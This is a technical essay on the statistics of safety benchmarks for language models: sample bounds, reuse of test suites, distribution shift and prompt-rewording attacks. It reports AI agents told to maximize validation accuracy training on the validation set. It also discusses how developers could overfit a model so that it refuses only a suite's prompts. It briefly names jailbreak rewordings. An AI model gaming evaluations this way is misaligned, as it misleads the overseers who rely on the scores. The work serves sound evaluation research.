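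Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested the same approach on six suites, with between 29 and 82 models each. Their best result was on AIR-Bench 2024, where six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. On HarmBench, random prompts did just as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, random prompts did better, reaching a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive test reached only 0.82 with 3,000. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, found an advantage for adaptive tests on HarmBench, but they used different models and mainly measured errors in scores instead of rankings.

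Ranking models is also easier than measuring rare failures. A fixed test of 25 prompts estimated refusal strictness with a typical error of 0.047 in the score. That is accurate enough to separate a cautious model from a permissive one, but not to distinguish a failure rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. An adaptive test doesn't draw its prompts at random from D, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply, and the estimate is reliable only if the new model resembles those used to calibrate the test.

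### From factors to a VC dimension

Suppose results contained no randomness, and a model passed every prompt whose difficulty was at or below its ability and failed all the others. This is the class of length cutoffs with difficulty in place of length, so m prompts would give at most m + 1 patterns and d would be 1. This maximum stays the same if greater ability makes a model fail some of the prompts, as greater strictness does on OR-Bench-Hard, because each prompt's result still changes only once as ability increases.

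With k factors, a model has k abilities θ₁, …, θₖ. Suppose it passes prompt j when the score

aⱼ₁θ₁ + … + aⱼₖθₖ + cⱼ

is zero or more. The proof for half-spaces needs only a small change to show that no k + 1 prompts can be shattered. There are again numbers αⱼ, not all zero, for which the abilities cancel in the sum of αⱼ times the scores. Because of the constants cⱼ, this sum need not be zero, but it is the same for every model. Reversing all the signs if necessary makes it negative, or makes at least one αⱼ negative if it is zero. As before, no model can then pass exactly the prompts with positive αⱼ, because its sum would be too large, so d is at most k.

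Three factors would therefore give d ≤ 3. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, models could then produce at most 2.2 × 10¹⁰ of the roughly 10¹⁵²⁵ possible patterns on the 5,067 prompts. With ε = δ = 0.05, the simplified ε-net formula would require a model to pass about 3,850 random prompts without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5 percent or more. Existing suites could supply that many. Estimating every pass rate to within 0.05 would take about 133,000 prompts by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality.

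Research on language models gives some reason to expect linear structure in their outputs. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tabulated the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens after many combinations of prompts and partial responses. They could approximate the row for one prompt by a weighted sum of the rows for others, and the weights were similar across models. This structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early, so it doesn't come from the architecture alone. If the scores for every model's tendency to refuse obeyed the same exact linear relations, a model's scores on k prompts would determine its scores on all the others, and d would again be at most k. But the relations are approximate, and a small error can change the result on any prompt where the model is close to the line between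 refusing and not refusing.

### How well the three factors fit

The 77 percent refers to variance in the table of abilities, where each entry summarizes hundreds of results. Individual results are much harder to predict. In an appendix, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted factors directly to the results of 134 models on 5,055 prompts and tested the fit on models they had left out. The likelihoods they report imply that, with three factors, describing one left-out model's results takes about 2,800 bits on average. If three factors determined every result, 35 bits would be enough. Adding a fourth factor improved the predictions, but by less than adding the third.

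For 41 pairs of models with similar abilities, a 40-prompt test could not tell the two models apart on any suite. These pairs still had different results on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Any two of the 134 models differed on at least 284 prompts.

Some of these differences are noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated a suite on the same model, a median of 2.8 percent of results changed on Do-Not-Answer and 25 percent on TruthfulQA, whose judge is sensitive to small differences in wording. But models also have stable individual patterns. In another test, the researchers used 500 results to match each model to earlier records and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

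Randomness would not raise d if every model used the same random numbers. A model passes when its score exceeds a random threshold, so fixing the random number for a prompt only changes cⱼ, and the proof that d is at most k still holds. In a real evaluation, each model's responses have their own randomness. A developer who tests many versions can then select one that did well by chance, and the bound for k factors doesn't account for this.

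The number of factors also depends on the suites and judges. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant dimension in MultiJail, a suite of harmful requests in several languages. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) used a standard statistical test and found no common factor in suites for AI agents, though with only 18 models the test could easily have missed one. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combined the prompts of five suites with the judges of all five and found that changing the judge affected scores more than changing the prompts. The contextual harm factor may therefore partly reflect how its suites are judged. The two suites that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two of the eight whose judges search responses for set phrases.

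Evaluators don't need factors to cover existing models, because the formula for finite classes requires only 1,790 random prompts for a list of 192 models and an error of 0.05. A low-dimensional class would be most useful for future models, but the evidence is weakest for those models. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their estimates of difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models they tested. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports that, on tests of general ability, when researchers selected questions using weaker models and then tested the strongest 30 percent, all but one of the selection methods did worse than a simple random sample.

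Developers can also deliberately make a model depart from the usual factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either in their weakest category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. These instructions barely changed the models' estimated abilities, but the resulting combinations of passes and failures fitted the usual structure so poorly that a statistical check flagged 90 percent of models given the first instruction and 97 percent of those given the second, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade the check. Training allows finer control than a written instruction, and if H includes every model that a developer could make with even a small adapter, d may be in the thousands.

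## Choosing or training a model on the suite that scores it

A developer who tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score usually picks one that was lucky on the test prompts. Suppose 1,000 versions each fail 5 percent of prompts, independently of one another. On 520 random prompts, a version fails 26 on average, but the best of the 1,000 typically fails only 11 or 12 (just over 2 percent).

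A class containing every setting of a network's weights covers this kind of selection, but its bound is vacuous. The class is also far larger than necessary, because this developer was choosing among only 1,000 versions. If the developer fixed those versions before the evaluator drew the prompts, H can contain just those versions, and the formula for finite classes requires only 2,120 prompts for ε = δ = 0.05.

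### When earlier scores shape later models

Developers usually look at one model's score before deciding what to try next, rather than working from a fixed list. This is adaptive reuse of the suite. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that it invalidates the usual guarantee, because the later models are no longer independent of the test data. The list has to contain every model that some sequence of scores could have led to, not just the models the developer tested, because a different draw of prompts could have produced different scores and therefore different models. A suite of m prompts has m + 1 possible scores, so there can be as many as (m + 1)^(k − 1) candidates for the k-th model. The logarithm of this number grows linearly with k.

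*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack which shows that the error from reusing a test set can be that large. Suppose a contestant has to predict 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and sees the score of each. The best list will be right on about 52.6 percent of the labels. The contestant can do better by taking the lists that scored above 50 percent, about half of them, and using their majority vote for each label. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a normal approximation, the result scores about 61 percent, although its accuracy on any other labels is 50 percent. With k submissions and m labels, the excess over 50 percent grows like √(k/m), so a developer can produce an error of ε with a number of submissions proportional to ε²m.

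*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares how many samples are needed to answer k questions to within ε. Leaving out constants, the number is (log k)/ε² if the analyst fixes the questions in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the number is k/ε² when the answers are exact averages over the sample, and about √k/ε² when random noise is added to them. For 1,000 questions, log k is about 7 and √k is about 32.

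Noise helps because it hides the contribution of individual prompts. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) introduced this approach using differential privacy, which limits how much any one data point can change the probabilities of the answers. A developer who receives such answers learns little about which prompts the suite contains and can't tune a model to them. If the noise is about as large as ε, each score is still accurate to about ε, and one prompt's influence on all k answers together is roughly √k/(mε). Bassily and colleagues proved that the answers stay accurate for fresh data if this influence is at most about ε, so m ≈ √k/ε² prompts are enough. According to *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023), no computationally efficient method can improve on √k when the tolerated error is 0.1, under a standard assumption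 from cryptography.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoided the √k factor by releasing fewer new scores. In their method, the Ladder, the evaluator first chooses a step size η. If a new model's measured failure rate is more than η below the lowest rate published so far, the evaluator publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the developer sees the old published rate again.

The record can fall by η only about 1/η times, so most answers repeat the one before. To describe all the answers, it is enough to list the rounds with a new record and the value of each record, which takes at most

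(1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η)

bits for k submissions. With k = 1,000 and η = 0.05 this is about 358 bits, so there are at most 2^358 models that the developer could have submitted. The formula for a finite list then applies. With about 50,400 random prompts, the published record is within 0.1 of the true failure rate of the best model so far, with 95 percent confidence. For a million submissions, 80,800 prompts are enough. These are large numbers, but they grow very slowly with k. In exchange, developers get no score for a model that doesn't set a record.

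When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. They also suggested that the Ladder explains why people can often reuse test data without much harm. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the record are in effect following the Ladder.

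### Reused test sets in practice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. Researchers had been tuning models on the old collections for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If overfitting had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. A lower pass rate on a rebuilt safety suite therefore does not by itself show that developers overfitted to the old one.

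*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings from more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants could check the public rankings repeatedly, while the final rankings came from data that the organizers used only once. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

More recent experiments had similar results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed automated searches for good training settings and found no overfitting from the search in about 60 percent of them. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and picked the best of every 30, using either separate validation data or the test set itself. Choosing with the test set raised the scores by a small but statistically significant amount, but it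 barely changed the rankings, provided all the models were treated the same way.

Safety suites have less protection against overfitting than typical machine learning test sets, partly because they are smaller. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), machine learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand examples. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, 10,000 prompts guarantee an error of at most 0.023, but 520 prompts guarantee only an error of at most 0.10.

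### Models that fit in a short message

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests another explanation for the lack of overfitting, that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. If someone builds a model from a short message and has no other information about the test data, there are no more possible models than possible messages, so the bound for finite classes applies even if the writer of the message has seen thousands of scores.

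Bertran and colleagues had an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, ranging from predicting incomes to language modelling. The agent saw each model's score on a validation set, which corresponds to the suite. A second agent summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent then built a model from this message and the training data, without access to the validation set or the first agent's code. The researchers repeated this for 41 models that had set new records. In 38 cases the rebuilt model did better than the original or fell short by no more than 5 percent. When the third agent got an empty message, it only matched the first agent's earliest attempts.

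This is good evidence that the strategies were simple, but the guarantee is weak and covers only the rebuilt model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed error for 32-token messages is about 0.20, because the formula counts every possible string of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish.

To get a guarantee for the original model, Bertran and colleagues limited the feedback instead. In this version of the Ladder, the agent learned only whether each model beat the record. It got 50 attempts but had to stop after seven records. The first attempt always sets a record, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in C(49, 6) ways, or about 14 million. With 5,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the measured error rate is within 2.4 percentage points of the true one for the first record and within 4.7 points for the seventh. On all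 eight tasks, agents with this feedback did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs, and many of the agents trained on the examples. For 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. None of these 38 models could be rebuilt from a 128-token message with its validation score intact. The same test wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 as overfit. An evaluator who can rerun a developer's work from a short description could therefore use this method to detect overfitting. The method is less reliable if the agent that rebuilds the model already knows the validation data from its own training, as it may well with a public suite such as AdvBench.

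*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* uses a similar count for AI agents that modify themselves. The evaluator returns only a decision to accept or reject each change, and divides δ among all possible histories of decisions. In experiments that searched for a better classifier over 200 rounds, up to 20.7 percent of the changes accepted by existing methods were not real improvements. Every change accepted by the new method was a real improvement, and the final classifiers were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

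### Suites with several scores

The Ladder works because there is only one best score to beat. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied leaderboards that score models on d criteria and let users choose how to weight them. A model with an unremarkable overall score can still be the best under another weighting. As a result, many more submissions reveal something about the test data. For fixed d and accuracy, the number of samples needed still grows only like log k. But once d reaches a certain multiple of log k, it grows like √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive questions.

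Allouah and Duchi also attacked four benchmarks of general ability, using archived results of language models. They chose two models with different strengths and submitted thousands of routers, each of which used a random rule to choose which model answered each prompt. The final router followed a majority vote of the rules that had done well, as in Blum and Hardt's attack. They called it a false winner if it ranked first on the reused prompts but not on held-out ones. The table shows how often this happened in 250 trials per benchmark. In the first column of results, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the second, the attacker saw a router's scores on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one.

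| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100.0% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out prompts. The attacks were deliberate and used 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary development has the same problem.

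Safety suites that publish a pass rate for each category of harm also give developers several records to beat. This suggests that such suites become unreliable sooner than suites with a single score, though Allouah and Duchi did not test this inference. The size of the effect would depend on how developers use the categories. If they look at one category at a time and respond only to improvements of at least 5 percentage points, a suite with ten categories allows up to 201 successive records, compared with 21 for a single score. The loss of reliability would then reach √k only if there were about as many categories as submissions. If developers also weigh categories against one another, a number of categories proportional to log k could be enough to reach √k. Evaluators could reduce the risk by publishing category pass rates only after development has finished.

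### Description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds

The formula for a finite list gives each model an equal share of the tolerated failure probability δ. An evaluator can also divide δ unequally, by choosing a probability distribution P over the models before drawing the prompts and giving model h the share δP(h). The shares still add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true pass rates of every model h then differ by at most

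√([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ)] / (2m)).

P is called the prior. If P(h) is 1/N for each of N models, this is the earlier formula. A prior can also come from a code that describes each model in binary digits, as long as no description is the beginning of another. A model with a b-bit description then gets P(h) = 2^(−b), and ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69b. If a model existed before the draw, its billions of weights add nothing to b, because the description only has to specify what the developer changed afterwards.

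The same division of δ applies to perfect scores. A model that passes 520 random prompts has a failure rate of at most 0.57 percent if the developer finished it before the prompts were drawn. If the developer changed the model after the draw and the change takes 80 bits to describe, the limit is 10.6 percent. For a 1,000-bit change, it is 74 percent.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this to a developer who picks a model at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the results. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which measures how far Q is from the prior. The two quantities are equal if Q puts all its probability on a single model h.

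A new instruction at the start of a model's input is one kind of change with a short description. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) describes an automated search for an instruction that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech. The prior was the probability that a language model gives to an instruction after reading a short description of the task. The search chose "Is this hate speech?", which had a probability of about 1 in 37 million and therefore raised the bound as much as choosing from a list of 37 million equally likely instructions would. With this instruction, Gemini misclassified 13.1 percent of 160 sample comments and 11.2 percent of the test comments. The paper reports an upper bound of 46.8 percent on the true error rate, with 90 percent confidence. The formula printed in the paper gives about 61 percent for these figures, but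 a sharper standard version gives about 37 percent, so the bound is not vacuous.

When the search optimized only for accuracy, it produced a much longer instruction that listed religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. Its error rate was lower on the sample (8.7 percent) and higher on the test comments (14.1 percent), though the latter difference could be due to chance. Its bound for 160 comments was 95.3 percent.

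*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rates of judges that classify responses as safe or unsafe. The paper adapts five existing judges, with up to 8 billion weights, by training very small adapters and compressing them. At the extreme, the adapter for an 8-billion-weight judge takes only 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a set of 300,567 labelled prompt-response pairs, the smallest type of adapter gave upper bounds on the error rate of 16.9 to 22.6 percent, depending on the judge. Standard LoRA adapters took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and their bound was 100 percent. Judges with LoRA adapters were still 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more accurate on test data, so a tighter bound does not imply a more accurate judge.

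Lamb and colleagues used the same examples to train the judges and to calculate the bounds, which is valid because each bound holds for every possible adapter at once. Small adapters gave non-vacuous bounds with as few as 792 examples. The guarantee holds only while the model under evaluation, its settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same. It is also too weak to measure rare failures, since a judge that could be wrong 17 percent of the time can't reliably distinguish a 1 percent failure rate from a 2 percent one.

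### Training on the suite's own prompts

A developer who only selects models by their scores learns a few digits about the suite from each score, but training on the prompts can store the whole suite in the model. Fregonara and colleagues found that picking the best of 30 models on the test set inflated the scores slightly. Training on the test set raised accuracy to 100 percent on both image tasks and to between 98.9 and 100 percent on three language tasks.

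If a model was trained on the suite's prompts, its pass rate on them doesn't show how it will handle new ones, because a model that refuses only the suite's prompts would score just as well. The pass rate can support a guarantee about new prompts only if the training could change very little, as with an 80-bit adapter, and ordinary fine-tuning changes far more. The training may still have made the model safer, but finding out requires new prompts that played no part in development.

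Developers can also overfit to a suite without training on it. If they see which of the 520 prompts a model failed, they receive up to 520 bits. The next model could then be any of 2^520 possible models, and the formula for finite classes guarantees only that its measured and true pass rates are within 0.59. Developers who can read the prompts don't need results, because they can write a rule that refuses exactly those requests. Noisy scores and the Ladder therefore protect a suite only while its prompts are secret, so they can't protect AdvBench, whose prompts anyone can download.

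## Prompts from another distribution and prompts altered by an attacker

Testing a finished model on a suite of prompts drawn at random from a distribution D is enough to estimate its failure rate under D. But users may send prompts from a different distribution, D′, and attackers may rewrite a refused request until the model complies. In both cases the failure rate in use can be far higher than the measured one, and testing on more prompts from D will not reveal the difference.

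### How far a pass rate can shift

The total variation distance between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no prompts in common. A model's true pass rates under D and D′ never differ by more than this distance, a fact that Wu and colleagues also use. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails prompt x. Its failure rate under D′ minus its failure rate under D is

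Σ f(x) [D′(x) − D(x)],

summed over all prompts. Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the model fails exactly the prompts that are more common under D′. It then equals the total variation distance, so no smaller limit holds for every model.

Suppose 98 percent of the prompts in use come from D and 2 percent are of a kind that D never produces, such as requests in a language missing from the suite. The total variation distance is 0.02. If the model passes 520 random prompts from D, its failure rate under D is at most 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence. Its failure rate in use could still be as high as

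0.98 × 0.57% + 2% ≈ 2.6%.

A hundred times as many clean results from D would lower this limit only to 2.01 percent, which allows up to about 20,000 failures a day on a service that handles a million prompts a day. The limit falls much further, to about 0.74 percent, if the model also passes 150 random prompts in the missing language.

Real categories of harm can make up this small a share of use. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content accounts for 5.9 percent of prompts, violence and extremism for 0.8 percent and self-harm for 0.05 percent, according to Yu and colleagues. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the category's share of use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of the self-harm prompts in AIR-Bench 2024, which would mean a self-harm failure on about one in 90,000 user prompts. But the calculation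 is valid only if the benchmark's self-harm prompts resemble a random sample of those that users send, and the two sets come from different sources.

### Distances that samples can measure

An evaluator often has samples from D and D′ but doesn't know the probabilities of individual prompts. Such samples are little help in estimating total variation distance directly. Two samples of long prompts from the same log may have no prompt in common, and comparing prompt frequencies would then give a distance of 1.

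Shai Ben-David and colleagues proposed a distance between distributions that depends on the model class H. For pass/fail results, it is the largest difference between D and D′ in the failure rate of any model in H. Their version, set out in *Multimodal Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), multiplies this difference by 2. According to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), finite samples are enough to estimate the distance if H has a finite VC dimension. This follows from uniform convergence in both samples.

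For length cutoffs, the class-specific distance depends only on the distributions of prompt lengths. English and Finnish prompts with the same length distribution have a class-specific distance of 0, even though their total variation distance is 1. By Massart's inequality, 738 prompts from each distribution are enough to estimate the class-specific distance to within 0.1 with 90 percent confidence. For an arbitrary class with VC dimension d = 10, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality requires 408,000 from each for the same guarantee.

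To estimate the distance for a richer class, an evaluator can look for the rule in H that best identifies which sample a prompt came from. If H contains the opposite of every rule in it, the estimated distance is 1 minus the sum of the best rule's error rates on the two samples. If that rule misclassifies 30 percent of each sample, the distance is 0.4. In practice, researchers train a classifier for this task, as *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes. The estimate depends heavily on H; in an example from *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a linear classifier and a more flexible one gave very different distances for the same data. If H shatters the two samples together, the estimate is always 1, and the class of all settings of a large language model's weights can probably shatter any samples of practical size.

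There is also a simpler option. An evaluator with a random sample from D′ can run the model on it and use the binomial interval. The distance helps mainly when nobody can judge the results on D′, for example because the right verdicts are unknown. Ben-David and colleagues' main theorem covers that case for rules that label prompts, such as a filter that marks requests as harmful or harmless. As *UDALM* (2021) states it, a rule's error rate under D′ is at most

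error rate under D + ½ d(D, D′) + C.

Here d(D, D′) is twice the largest difference between D and D′ in how often two rules in H disagree. C is the smallest combined error rate on D and D′ that any single rule in H achieves.

The proof compares the filter with the rule that achieves C. Under D′, the filter is wrong only where that rule is wrong or where the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most ½ d(D, D′) higher under D′ than under D. Under D, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

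Unlabelled prompts are enough to estimate d(D, D′), but not C. *UDALM* notes that researchers usually assume C is small and ignore it. That assumption is risky for safety filters, because attackers try to make harmful requests look like harmless ones. If they succeed, there may be no rule in H that works well on both distributions, which would make C large.

### Prompts that people chose because they cause failures

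Developers often build suites from prompts that broke an earlier model. Suppose the old model fails 1 percent of prompts in use, and a suite contains a random sample of those failures. The old model scores 0 percent on it, although it passes 99 percent of prompts in use. A new model passes 90 percent of the suite. If r is its failure rate on prompts that the old model passed, its failure rate in use is

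0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × r.

The suite contains no information about r, so the failure rate in use could be anywhere from 0.1 to 99.1 percent. A larger suite would only make the figure of 0.10 more precise.

Random variation in responses can also create a false improvement. Suppose the old model fails each prompt with probability 1 percent. The prompts it happened to fail are no harder than the rest, so it would pass about 99 percent of them on a second run. A developer who compared the two runs on those prompts would see the score rise from 0 to about 99 percent without any change to the model.

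Pass rates on suites written by red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, do not estimate the pass rate in use either. Red-teamers write prompts that they expect to work, and nobody knows how likely a given prompt was to end up in the suite. If they worked independently, the pass rate estimates, at best, how the model would do on further prompts from the same people. If they adjusted each prompt in light of earlier responses, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. These suites still help developers discover failures and check that they have fixed them.

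Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another suite of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. By one measure of wording, average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the suites and 0.057 between suite prompts and user queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same result. The suites clearly do not represent ordinary use. They could still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The similarity scores also don't limit how much a pass rate can shift, because they are not total variation distances.

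### Several known distributions at once

If an evaluator knows how likely each prompt was to enter the suite, weighting the results can correct for the selection. Besides their impossibility theorem for circuits, Wu and colleagues use such weights to evaluate a model under K known distributions, D₁ to D_K, which might describe the traffic of K different customers. The evaluator draws every prompt from a single distribution D₀. To estimate the failure rate under Dᵢ, each failure on a prompt x counts with weight

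Dᵢ(x) / D₀(x).

This makes the estimate correct on average, but a few very large weights can make it unstable. The χ² divergence of Dᵢ from D₀ measures this instability. It is the average of (weight − 1)² over prompts drawn from D₀, and the variance of one weighted result is at most 1 plus this divergence. The χ²-radius, V, is the smallest that the evaluator can make the largest of the K divergences by choosing D₀. If D₀ never produces some prompts that occur under Dᵢ, as with the missing language, the divergence is infinite.

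Wu and colleagues prove that the evaluator can estimate all K failure rates to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of prompts of order

(1 + V) log(K/δ) / ε².

Their method divides the prompts into blocks, calculates the weighted failure rate in each and takes the median. By Chebyshev's inequality, the rate from a block of at least 8(1 + V)/ε² prompts is off by more than ε with probability at most 1/8. The median is off by more than ε only if the rates from about half of the blocks are, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

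The reduction in prompts can be large when the distributions overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 customers, and each sends prompts from a different half of a common list, with every prompt in that half equally likely. If D₀ is uniform over the list, every weight is 0 or 2 and V is at most 1. Because no weight exceeds 2, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, and 8,478 prompts from D₀ are enough to estimate all 1,000 failure rates to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Testing each customer separately would require 2,120 prompts per customer, or 2.12 million in total.

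If the customers' prompts do not overlap, sharing brings almost no benefit, and Wu and colleagues prove that any method then needs at least on the order of K/ε² prompts. They also prove that the logarithm of K is unavoidable for some families of distributions, even when V is at most 1.

Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order V/ε² for evaluators who draw independently from a fixed D₀. The bound assumes that no weight is too large, which roughly means that no Dᵢ is concentrated on prompts that are extremely rare under D₀. Some condition like this seems necessary. Suppose a group of prompts has probability one in a thousand under Dᵢ and one in a billion under D₀. This group alone makes the divergence about 1,000, but ignoring it changes the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a different measure would give matching bounds without the condition.

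The method can cover infinitely many distributions if each is close, in total variation distance, to one on a finite list. For example, suppose prompts have n yes-or-no features, each present independently with the same unknown probability. Then on the order of √n log(n/(εδ))/ε² prompts are enough to cover every value of that probability at once.

Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows all the distributions exactly, which is unrealistic for free text. The problem is easier if customers send different mixes of the same ten categories of prompts, and prompts within a category have the same distribution for every customer. By testing 1,199 random prompts from each category, the evaluator can estimate all ten failure rates, and therefore the failure rate for any mix, to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

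### An attacker who alters each prompt

Attackers can reword a request without changing its purpose. Kaur mentions published attacks that put requests in the past tense, translate them, encode them or turn them into role-play, and argues that refusing particular wordings is different from reliably avoiding the harm. Researchers have studied a similar problem in image recognition for years. The thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) reports that when an attacker could make small changes to each image, the best models classified only about 66 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 38 percent on ImageNet.

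To define the problem for a suite, let U(x) be the set of versions of prompt x that the attacker may send, including x itself. The model robustly fails x if it fails at least one prompt in U(x). The robust failure rate is the probability that it robustly fails a prompt drawn from D. If responses are random, the definition must also state how many attempts the attacker gets at each version.

The robust failure rate can be much higher than the ordinary one. Suppose each prompt has 20 versions and the model fails 1 percent of the prompts in each version. If it always fails the same prompts, the robust failure rate is also 1 percent. If failures on different versions are independent, it is about 18 percent, and if no prompt fails in more than one version, it is 20 percent.

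The statistics do not change for one finished model, because each prompt still produces one result, a robust pass or a robust failure, and the results for different prompts are independent. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) uses the same idea to turn a problem with an attacker into one without. The evaluator therefore needs 738 prompts to estimate the robust pass rate to within 0.05, regardless of the size of U(x). With 20 versions of each prompt, this takes 14,760 responses, but they count as only 738 independent trials.

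This calculation requires the evaluator to find a failing version whenever one exists. An incomplete search misses some robust failures, so the measured rate is only a lower-bound estimate of the robust failure rate. If the search finds an existing failure with probability at least s, a clean result on 520 prompts limits the robust failure rate to 0.57 percent divided by s, or 5.7 percent for s = 0.1. If s is unknown, the result gives no upper limit. Kaur recommends measuring how often an attack procedure succeeds on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that almost no laboratory reports this. The procedure may work less well on the model under test than on that known model.

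When U(x) is too large to search, an evaluator can test random versions of each prompt and make a weaker claim. If at least 5 percent of a prompt's versions fail, 59 random versions will include a failure with at least 95 percent probability. If a model passes 59 random versions of each of 520 prompts, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.6 percent of prompts have a failure rate of 5 percent or more across their versions. Every prompt could still have one failing version in a million, and an attacker who can find those versions would succeed on every prompt.

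### How an attacker changes the VC dimension

A guarantee that holds for every model in a class depends on how many patterns of robust passes and failures the class can produce on a set of prompts. The robust VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set of prompts on which it can produce every possible pattern.

Cullina and colleagues prove that the adversarial VC dimension of half-spaces over n features is n + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension, if the attacker can change the features only by a limited amount. The worst change lowers a model's weighted score equally for every prompt, because the reduction depends only on the weights. The results under attack are therefore the ordinary results of another half-space with a larger constant.

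In other classes, the robust VC dimension can be far higher than the ordinary one. Cullina and colleagues construct classes with a VC dimension of 1 and a robust VC dimension of at least m, for any chosen m. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro do the same in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019). They start with m prompts whose sets of versions don't overlap. For each of the 2^m patterns of passes and failures, they add a model that fails one altered version of each prompt marked as a failure and passes everything else. Each altered version they choose is one that no other model fails.

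These models produce every robust pattern on the m prompts. But they can't shatter any two individual prompts in the ordinary sense, because at most one model fails any given prompt. Shattering two prompts would require one model that fails both and another that fails only the first, so two models would fail the first prompt.

Montasser and colleagues then combine such classes for every m into one class that still has VC dimension 1 but has infinite robust VC dimension. Under some distributions, a developer who chooses from this class after seeing the results can find a model with a perfect robust score and a very high robust failure rate, however large the suite is. Montasser and colleagues also show that, for any class with finite VC dimension, training can still produce a robust model by taking a majority vote of several models. The vote may not be in H, so this does not help an evaluator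 who needs to trust the robust score of every model in H.

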